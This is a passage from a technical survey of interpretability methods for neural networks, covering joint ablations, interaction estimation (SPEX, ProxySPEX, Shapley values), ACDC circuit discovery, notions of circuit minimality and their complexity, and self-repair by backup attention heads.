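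Bair and colleagues could use far fewer masks because they only wanted to find the top few heads for a whole task. COAR's budget makes sense for a researcher who needs to predict the effects of many different joint ablations on individual prompts.

### Interactions between components

A linear model can't represent the effect of two heads that matter only in combination. Suppose a network scores 80% when intact, 80% with either head A or head B ablated, and 40% with both ablated. Each head's separate effect is zero, but their joint effect is 40 percentage points.

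One way to represent such interactions is a Fourier transform, which writes the score as a sum with one coefficient for every possible set of components:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Here f(S) is the score with the set S ablated, and F(T) is the coefficient for the set T. The sign is negative if S contains an odd number of T's members. In the example, the coefficients are 70 for the empty set, 10 each for A and B, and −10 for the pair. With both heads ablated, the formula gives 70 − 10 − 10 − 10 = 40. If the two effects were additive, the pair's coefficient would be zero.

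For n components there are 2ⁿ coefficients, far too many to estimate one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few are large and design the masks to find them:

1. Choose masks that sort the coefficients into 256 groups and reveal only the sum of each group. Because large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one.
2. Repeat the masks with selected components switched, so that ablated ones are restored and intact ones are ablated. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its components were switched, so the pattern of sign changes identifies its members. An error-correcting code determines which components to switch, so the method can tolerate some misread signs.
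3. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which may leave only one large coefficient in other groups, and repeat the decoding.

SPEX uses three independent groupings, and its usual settings handle interactions of up to about five components. With these settings, it needs approximately 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n masks, or 38,400 for 1,024 components. Testing every set of five would take 9.3 trillion masks. However, Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on the words and sentences of a model's input, not on the model's internal components. Each mask hides about half of the input, and a language model is unlikely to work with half of its attention heads missing.

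Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that when a large group of inputs interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. Their method, *ProxySPEX*, uses this pattern to reduce the number of evaluations about tenfold. It evaluates random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. A tree that splits on one component and then on another can represent their interaction. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees without running the language model again. The trees are much less accurate when large groups interact strongly but the smaller groups within them don't.

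Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied three layers (96 heads) at a time, with 5,000 masks that each ablated about half of the heads. Collecting the data took about 2.5 hours on one H100 GPU. They used the results to choose which heads to remove while preserving accuracy on new questions. ProxySPEX consistently did better at this than both the Lasso, which ignores interactions, and the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in the later layers.

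Ninety-six heads form only 4,560 pairs, so the same budget would have been enough to test every head and every pair directly. Direct tests would show how two heads interact in an otherwise intact model. ProxySPEX instead estimates interactions when many other heads are missing, including interactions among three or more heads. There are 142,880 possible triples. The whole model has more than 500,000 pairs of heads, so direct testing is much less practical there.

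Modeling interactions may not be worth the extra evaluations when the goal is to find the most important heads. On GSM8K, Bair and colleagues found that ablating five heads chosen by ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 points for the balanced-mask method with 300. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method, because ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original budget, while the balanced-mask method had to search the whole model. ProxySPEX searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two most important heads.

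### Concentrating on the uncertain components

The regression methods choose all their masks in advance. An adaptive design can stop testing components that are clearly important or clearly unimportant and concentrate on the rest. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) does this for image classifiers, whose components are filters that detect visual patterns.

They measure importance with the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a group's success among its members. A component's Shapley value is the average effect of removing it, taken over all the orders in which the components could be removed. In the example with heads A and B, removing the second head lowers accuracy by 40 points, whichever head it is. Each head is removed second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 20 points.

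Calculating the values exactly would take an astronomical number of evaluations, so Ghorbani and Zou use random orders and two shortcuts:

- They stop measuring an order once the network's performance falls below a threshold, because removing more filters from a network that no longer works reveals almost nothing.
- They keep a confidence interval for each filter's value. To find the top k filters, they take more samples only for filters whose interval includes the kth-largest estimate.

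Suppose a researcher wants the top two filters and the second-largest estimate is 0.10. A filter with an interval from 0.15 to 0.25 is almost certainly in the top two, and one with an interval from −0.02 to 0.03 almost certainly isn't. Neither needs more samples, but a filter with an interval from 0.06 to 0.14 does. This is a form of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines to keep trying.

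On a network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for ordinary sampling. Stopping each order early saved nearly another factor of ten. On a larger network, Inception-v3, removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

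*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling rule to find important neurons in networks that learn a series of tasks. The rule works best when the top components have clearly higher values than the rest. If many have almost equal values, their intervals keep overlapping and the search needs many more samples.

### How many components to ablate at once

Larger masks test each component more often for the same number of evaluations, but they also make it less likely that effects will add up. Additivity fails for at least three reasons:

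- **The score reaches its minimum.** In Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues found two heads in layer 1 that each lower GSM8K accuracy by about 77 points. Adding their effects would predict an accuracy of −76% with both ablated.
- **One component's effect hides the others.** Once a mask includes either of those heads, accuracy is already near zero, so the result says almost nothing about the other heads in the mask. If each head appears in only two masks, losing one means losing half of the evidence about it.
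- **Components can replace one another.** Ablating either one does little damage, but ablating both does a lot.

Choosing a suitable metric can reduce the first two problems. Accuracy can't fall below zero, but the log-probability of the right answer can keep falling after the model starts getting the question wrong.

Mask size also changes what the regression estimates. As with the random subsets of Kramár and colleagues, each estimate includes the component's interactions with the others, multiplied by the probability that a mask ablates them. In the example with heads A and B, A has no effect alone but an interaction of 40 points with B. The estimate for A is 0.8 points if each mask ablates 2% of the heads, 4 points at 10% and 20 points at 50%. Small masks therefore give results close to those of separate ablations, and interactions get more weight as the masks grow. Shah and colleagues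 found a similar pattern with COAR, where estimates from masks that ablated 5% of the components better predicted the effects of small joint ablations, and estimates from 10% masks better predicted those of large ones.

The best ablation size is therefore the one closest to the ablations the researcher cares about, as long as the model still works well enough to give informative scores. For finding task-specific heads, Bair and colleagues ended up with masks of 1% to 5% of the model's heads. Butler and colleagues ablated half of the heads they studied, which was about 5% of the model's heads, and scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in each layer to compensate.

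Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used two mask sizes to check claims about the roles of heads in three language models. He first ablated heads one at a time to find the five most specific to each type of problem, such as arithmetic or comparing dates. He then tried to recover them with 256 masks of 32 heads, followed by 1,024 masks of 8 heads to reduce the general damage. Both sets ablated each head the same number of times, so the smaller masks needed four times as many evaluations.

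The random masks recovered the dominant arithmetic head in Qwen2.5-7B and the top head for questions about digits in Llama-3-8B, but they didn't recover all the top-five groups. Like the GSM8K results, this suggests that joint ablations are good at finding one or two dominant heads and less reliable for lower-ranked heads.

Five heads have only 31 possible combinations, so Quirke also measured the joint effect of every combination in each group. For Qwen's arithmetic heads, the separate effects on the log-probability of the right answer added up to 0.385, close to the joint effect of 0.364. For Llama's digit heads, the separate effects added up to 0.631, but the joint effect was 0.545, about 14% less. Additivity was a reasonable approximation for these small groups. A researcher who has used random masks to narrow 1,024 heads down to five can run the same 31 tests instead of assuming that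 the effects add up.

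## Finding a circuit by removing parts one after another

Joint ablations can find the components whose removal does the most damage. A researcher may also want to know which components are enough to produce the behavior on their own. One way to find out is to keep ablating parts of the model as long as the output hardly changes. This search is adaptive because each test starts from what the earlier tests left in place.

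### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the whole model as the circuit, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, ablate the incoming connections one at a time by replacing what each one carries with its value on a contrasting prompt. Leave all earlier removals in place.
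4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. If ablating the connection raised it by less than τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.

This method takes one test per connection. GPT-2 Small has 32,923 connections if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, so testing them all on 50 prompts takes about 1.6 million forward passes. Once a component has lost all its outgoing connections, it can't affect the output, so the researcher can remove its incoming connections without testing them. On a coarser graph of the same model, one run took 8 minutes on a single GPU. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took hours.

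Adapting saves few tests in ACDC because each result usually settles only one connection, whereas one result in adaptive search on a causal graph can orient many edges. It does change the background for each test, since parts already discarded stay removed. In the earlier example, ablating head A or head B alone does no damage, but ablating both does. Testing each head separately would therefore discard both. ACDC discards the one it visits first and then keeps the other, because removing it now does damage.

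The order of visits therefore determines which of two interchangeable connections stays in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues visited later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. In one of their experiments, changing the order changed the results.

The threshold matters more. The table shows circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions in a small model:

| Circuit | Connections | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
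|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

With the higher threshold, ACDC nearly reproduced the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. But both of these small circuits have a negative logit difference, meaning that on average they give a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one. A circuit can therefore match a published one without reproducing the model's behavior.

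The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the KL divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.005, ACDC removed 1,119 connections, which could have raised the divergence to 5.6. It rose to only 0.33, but a researcher has to measure the final circuit to know that.

On a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which belonged to the circuit found by hand. Other settings gave worse results. On a scale where 1 means perfect recovery of the hand-found circuit, ACDC scored 0.85 on this task with KL divergence as the metric and 0.46 with the task's own metric. On IOI, the same change of metric lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.59.

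The type of ablation matters too. On two tiny transformers with known, built-in circuits, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it set ablated connections to zero, but scored 0.68 and 0.20 when it used values from a contrasting input. On IOI, setting them to zero instead lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.54. A researcher who doesn't already know the circuit can't tell from these results which settings to use.

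### What counts as minimal

Researchers generally want small circuits because small circuits are easier to understand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. Each definition starts from a yes-or-no test of whether a circuit works, such as whether its KL divergence from the full model stays below a fixed limit.

Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six components and outputs 1 if an odd number of them equal 1. Component 1 copies x₂. Components 2 and 3 both copy x₁. Components 4 and 5 both equal 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and component 6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs x₂. A circuit works if it also always outputs x₂.

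| Kind of circuit | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one known component breaks it | 1 and 6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

The circuit with components 1, 2 and 3 is locally minimal, but removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which works alone. The circuit with 2 and 4 has nothing to spare, yet it is still twice the smallest size. (Hadad and colleagues give components 1 to 5 as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal.)

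One greedy pass through the components, as in ACDC, doesn't guarantee even local minimality, because later removals can make a component unnecessary after it has been tested and kept. The researcher can guarantee local minimality by repeating the process until a pass removes nothing. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component, and 32,923 connections would take about 542 million tests.

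These guarantees also assume a fixed standard for whether a circuit works. ACDC instead compares each circuit with the one just before it, so the standard can loosen slightly with each removal.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the search for small circuits in MLP-only networks, with single neurons as components. It proves that deciding whether a working circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete, even if the circuit has to match the network on only one input. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem for every network unless P = NP.

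Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out a mismatch on every input, and the problem is complete for a class one level above NP.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Keeping the network shallow or the circuit small doesn't make the problem tractable in general either.

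These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a method that works well on most trained networks. Training might produce a structure that makes small circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The single-input problem can also be translated into Boolean satisfiability, which solvers often handle well in practice despite its worst-case difficulty. If a researcher has already narrowed the search to 20 components, trying all roughly one million combinations is feasible on a small model.

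ACDC runs in polynomial time, so researchers should not expect it to find the smallest circuit reliably. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

### Fifteen tests instead of 32,000

If a quasi-minimal circuit is enough, binary search finds one in about log₂ of the number of components. Adolfi and colleagues proved this for networks of neurons, and the same procedure works for connections:

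1. Put the connections in a list. The search assumes that the full model works and that removing everything breaks it.
2. Remove the first half of the list and test what remains.
3. If it still works, try removing more of the list. If it doesn't, try removing less. Halve the remaining range each time.
4. Stop when removing the first k connections leaves a working circuit but removing the first k + 1 doesn't.

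For 32,000 connections, this takes at most 15 tests. The result is a working circuit and one connection, number k + 1 on the list, whose removal breaks the circuit.

The guarantee covers nothing else. Suppose the model has eight connections and needs only the second. Removing the first four breaks the model, and so does removing the first two, but removing the first alone doesn't. The search therefore returns connections 2 to 8, six of which are useless. It would have returned only the needed connection if that connection had been last on the list, and the whole model if it had been first.

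A connection whose removal breaks the circuit may not be essential to the full model, because the search may already have removed another connection that could do the same job.

A good order makes the result much more useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to guide the search. For example, a researcher could rank the connections by attribution patching, with the smallest estimated effects first. The search would then need only 15 tests to choose a cutoff in the ranking, but the circuit would still contain every useless connection that the estimates placed after the cutoff.

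### Guarantees over a whole region of inputs

A circuit that works on every tested prompt may fail on others. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives a related example that removes inputs instead of parts of the model. A classifier reads each image of a digit as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, but 15 were needed to do so over all 4.3 billion possible combinations of values.

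Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's over a continuous region of inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a sample image. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that takes a single image and gives both outputs. A verification program then bounds the difference between the outputs over the whole region, and the search removes a component only if this bound is within a chosen tolerance.

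They compared this with a greedy search that tested only sample images. The table shows average circuit sizes, and the share of the sample-tested circuits that worked over the whole region:

| Dataset | Components in network | Size, tested on samples | Worked over region | Size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
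| MNIST (digits) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the circuits tested on samples failed somewhere in the region, and fixing them required only about one to three extra components. The main drawback was the longer running time, since the searches on samples took less than a second.

Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit against replacing the ablated components with any values they could take on images in a region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by setting ablated components to zero or to their average passed this stricter test. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 components, so a certified circuit may not provide a simple explanation.

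These networks are tiny compared with language models, yet each test on CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds. At that speed, testing 32,000 connections would take 15 days. Verification becomes much harder as networks grow, and transformers remain a major challenge for verification programs.

### When greedy removal is enough

One greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. To see why, suppose the final circuit contained a smaller working circuit that left out component c. When the search tested removing c, all of the smaller circuit's components were still present, so by monotonicity the test would have passed and the search would have removed c.

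Monotonicity fails when components cancel each other. Suppose a network adds three components with values r, −r and x, so that its output is x. The third component is a working circuit by itself, but adding only the first breaks it. A greedy search that sets removed components to zero keeps all three, because removing any one of them changes the output. Language models also contain attention heads that lower the score of the right answer, so researchers can't assume that the usual tests are monotonic.

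Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic under these conditions:

- It certifies the circuit over a region of inputs and, at the same time, over all replacement values from a region at least as large.
- Any mixture of component values from different inputs in the larger region could also arise from a single input in that region.

The condition on mixtures is hard to meet. If two neurons always have the same value, for example, no single input can give one neuron its value from one image and the other neuron its value from a second image.

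With a monotonic test, researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is as small as possible. If removing a group of components breaks the full model, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. Hadad and colleagues test single components, pairs and triples, then calculate the smallest set that includes at least one member of every group that broke the model. No working circuit can be smaller than this set. In some runs on the digit network, the greedy circuit was exactly this size and therefore as small as possible.

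A network of 31 components has only 4,991 singles, pairs and triples. With 32,000 connections, there would be 512 million pairs alone.

### Different circuits from the same model

More tests can make a circuit smaller or extend its guarantee to more inputs, but they can't show that it is the only circuit for a behavior. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change with the data and the settings. They used EAP and its variants, including EAP-IG, but not ACDC. They calculated the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either.

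On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the lowest overlaps between a median circuit and the circuits from seven combinations of settings were 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on the task of predicting a later year. These circuits are very small. The two behind the IOI figure had nine and six connections, and shared one.

The IOI result is weak evidence that a model has several good circuits, because all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The year task is more informative because a circuit of 10 connections and one of 28 shared only three connections, yet each disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts.

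Changing the data also changed the circuits. When Méloux and colleagues drew new random samples from the same prompts, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56 across all their models and tasks. With newly generated or paraphrased prompts, it was about 0.8.

Replacing gradient estimates with exact patches wouldn't remove all of this variation. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. Using more prompts would steady the averages, but the circuit would still depend on the choice of metric, ablation and contrasting prompt. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 random resamples of the prompts, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8.

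However, two circuits can look different and still work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits for one copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to predict D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and ran ACDC three times for each model and condition.

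The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare-token and common-token prompts also left the behavior intact.

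Repeated runs with equally common tokens also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that when several connections can do the same job, small differences in the data determine which ones greedy removal keeps.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a token after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. In six models where direct ablations had confirmed that copying and recall used different components, the tests detected differences in both the circuits and their function. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying.

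They have good evidence for a shared mechanism in this copying task, but it covers only connections between whole components. The same head could still treat rare and common tokens differently at particular positions or through different internal features. The result also doesn't explain the low overlaps that Méloux and colleagues found with other methods, mostly from circuits that reproduced the model poorly.

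The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search removed. In the copying experiments, this raised the circuits' measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead recommend keeping only the selected connections and testing each circuit on prompts from the other conditions. A researcher can find the stable part of a circuit by running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

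## Backup components that single ablations miss

A component can matter a great deal to a behavior and still show almost no effect when a researcher ablates it. The best-known case comes from indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads called name movers attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names, and how much each group of heads adds to it directly:

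| Source | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Measured margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers supply nearly the whole margin, but ablating all three lowers it by only 0.28. Eight heads that earlier researchers had identified as backups then triple their contribution. The contributions of the other 133 heads shift by about as much in total, so the known backups account for about half of the compensation.

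Ablating only the eight backup heads lowers the margin by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67).

Self-repair also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. When they ablated middle layers, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the leading answer's lost logit. Some later attention layers contributed more to that logit, and some late MLPs lowered it less. Researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, causes self-repair, but this model was trained without dropout.

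### When either one suffices

Two components can each show no effect when ablated alone because the other does the same job, like heads A and B in the earlier example of joint ablation. In the simplest case, A and B each output 1, and the model gets the right answer (1) if at least one of them is working. Single ablations miss both components, and so do gradients. If the output is a + b − ab, its slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when B is working, and likewise for b when A is working. Attribution patching relies on these gradients, so it gives both components a score of zero.

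This is a failure of faithfulness in the causal-graph sense, because A and B both influence the output but changing either one alone doesn't affect it. Unlike the canceling routes from W to Z, redundancy doesn't depend on an exact coincidence. If the output is a + b capped at 1, ablating either one alone has no effect whenever both values are above 1, such as 1.2 and 1.7.

Conmy and colleagues built a tiny model of this kind to test circuit searches. ACDC found one of the two components, and a gradient-based method found neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests also searching in the opposite direction. The researcher starts from a run on a contrasting prompt, in which neither component contributes to the answer, and restores one component at a time. Restoring either component brings the answer back, so the search finds both.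 But this search can miss components that are needed together, because restoring only one does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two searches. Their analysis assumes that nothing else lies between the redundant components' target and the output.

The researcher could also test combinations directly, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports testing every combination of ten heads on this task, which took 1,024 ablations for each sample of prompts. Sparse methods such as SPEX need fewer tests, but only if few interactions are large.

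### Measuring every component twice

Conditional co-ablation avoids testing pairs by starting from a set of components that the researcher already knows to be important. In the indirect-object task, this set S contains the three name movers. The method has four steps:

1. Ablate each remaining component in the otherwise intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate all of S together and record the new output.
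3. With S still ablated, ablate each remaining component again and measure the further change.
4. Rank the components by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 3.

The score of a component u is

growth(u) = E(u, with S ablated) − E(u, with S intact)

where E is the size of the change in the output. For each prompt, Gong and colleagues calculate the change in every token's logit, then take the variance of these changes, weighted by the probabilities the intact model gave the tokens. They average the result over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, since it leaves the probabilities the same. The researcher doesn't have to specify a right answer.

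In the two-component example, let S be A. B's effect is 0 before A is removed and 1 afterward. Add a component Z that also outputs 1 but influences nothing. Z's effect is 0 both times, so the growth score distinguishes it from B.

B and Z have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so any score calculated from these three standard measurements of the intact model must rank them equally. Gong and colleagues use a similar construction in their proof. Their result doesn't cover every measurement of the intact model. In their tests, ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers identified the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did.

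### One measurement for all the interactions

Testing pairs can miss backups even when the researcher has the budget for it. If a third component, C, also suffices on its own, the model fails only when A, B and C are all ablated, so ablating any one or two of them has no effect.

Conditional co-ablation still detects B if S contains A and C. To see why, define the interaction of a group as its joint effect minus the effects and interactions of all the smaller groups inside it. The joint effect of ablating A, B and C is then

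A + B + C + AB + AC + BC + ABC

where each single letter is a separate effect and each longer term is an interaction. The joint effect of ablating only A and C is A + C + AC. Subtracting this leaves B + AB + BC + ABC, which is the effect of ablating B once A and C are gone. Subtracting B's effect in the intact model leaves AB + BC + ABC, the sum of all its interactions with the removed set. In this example, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

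The same subtraction works for a removed set of any size and doesn't assume that effects are additive. It gives only the total of B's interactions with the removed components, so it can't show which one B replaces, and positive and negative interactions can cancel. The growth score differs slightly from this total because it compares the sizes of the two effects. If a backup has no effect in the intact model, the growth score equals the size of the total.

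### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues used 96 prompts to rank the 141 heads other than the name movers. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

| Effect measured by | Intact model only | Name movers ablated | Growth between the two |
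|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The version of attribution patching that corrects for canceling effects had the best intact-model score, 0.665. Its growth score was 0.938, close to the 0.941 for ablation. Comparing the two states therefore matters much more than choosing between ablations and gradients.

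Despite the high AUC, only four of the top eight heads and six of the top twenty were known backups. Some of the others may be undocumented backups. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond, the margin fell by a further 0.90. It fell by a further 0.57 when they held the eight known backups instead, and by an average of 0.27 when they held eight random heads.

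Several controls support the result:

- **Removing the wrong heads.** From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in output. Growth after removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so general disruption doesn't explain the result.
- **Freezing normalization.** Ablating a head changes how the model rescales the residual stream, which can alter every later contribution. Holding the scaling factors fixed raised the AUC to 0.983.
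- **Different labels.** The original researchers identified the backups by ablating the name movers, which favors any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues made a second list of five dormant heads without ablating the name movers. The AUC on this list was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, although three of the five heads were also on the first list.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Growth correlated positively with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated four heads that continue repeated sequences, then also ablated ten more heads chosen by each method. Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation always did more damage than ablating random ones. But averaged over model families, ablating heads chosen by AtP*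 in the intact model did just as much damage as ablating those chosen by conditional co-ablation.

### What it costs, and what it needs to know

Conditional co-ablation takes two evaluations per candidate plus one for the removed set, or 283 for 141 candidates. Testing all pairs of the 144 heads would take 10,296. Neither figure includes the run of the intact model. Pairing each candidate with each of the three name movers takes 567 evaluations and gave a slightly lower AUC, 0.927. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads and 48 prompts, the full procedure took six minutes on one GPU.

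The gradient versions take even less computation. Plain attribution patching in both states needs about two forward and two backward passes per prompt, so a researcher with a large model could reasonably start with it and use ablations to check the highest-ranked components.

All these savings depend on knowing the first set. A researcher who doesn't know it could treat each head in turn as the first set, but that requires ablating every pair of heads and would still miss backups that respond only when several heads are ablated.

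The first set doesn't have to be complete, since supplying one name mover instead of three also gave an AUC of 0.94. Including heads that don't belong does more harm. Adding four such heads lowered the AUC to 0.74.

Self-repair makes the first set harder to find, since the three name movers' single-ablation effects add up to only 0.30. Their direct contributions to the output are much easier to see. To make their second list, Gong and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the right name and copy it, then took the three with the largest direct contributions, which were the three name movers. To search this way, they had to know what kind of head performs the task, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar behavior may not.

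### When the most important parts still stand out

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found that self-repair was usually incomplete. They argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so these will still rank highest even if self-repair greatly reduces their measured effects. For example, if the true effects are 5, 3 and 0.1, and self-repair hides 70% of the two largest, the measured effects are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.1.

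This argument works for finding primary components but not dormant backups, which have no large effect in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda also warn that repair can be complete, or even excessive, on narrow sets of prompts, and that uneven repair can put borderline components on the wrong side of a cutoff. Repair is nearly complete on the indirect-object task, where the margin falls by only about a ninth of the name movers' direct contribution.

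Some of the repair comes from the final normalization step rather than from backup components. This step divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the step amplifies everything that remains. If the factor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They suggest freezing the normalization during ablations or avoiding zero ablation, which distorts the size of the stream most.

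Repair may also be less complete in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, choosing ablations that removed similar direct contributions. They then repeated the test with selected backup heads held at their original outputs. The table shows three of the models, in logits:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held |
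|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

In the smallest model, the margin rose slightly after the ablation. In the largest, the damage was about two thirds of the removed contribution, so ablation measured the retrieval heads' contribution more accurately. But the larger models still had backups, because preventing their response increased the damage by 0.30 logits in Pythia-12B. It took 34 heads to account for at least 90% of the positive response in the 12-billion-parameter model, compared with one head in the 1-billion-parameter model. These results all come from a single task.

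### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) disputes that components take over for ablated ones at all. It argues that a component that seems to step in was already working against the ablated one in the intact model, and that when ablation removes the signal it was opposing, the end of that opposition looks like repair.

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues instead vary the signal gradually. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers and measure a component's activation on both. Setting the activation to a value v on one prompt is then a dose of

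λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the average of the two activations and Δ is the other prompt's activation minus this one's. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the component its value on the other prompt.

Suppose the activation is 3 on this prompt and 1 on the other. Setting it to the average, 2, is a dose of 0, but setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past the other prompt's dose of −1. Standard ablations therefore give different doses to different components and prompts. When Ahmad and colleagues set two of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads to their averages, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

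Within that range, they found that a later component's contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

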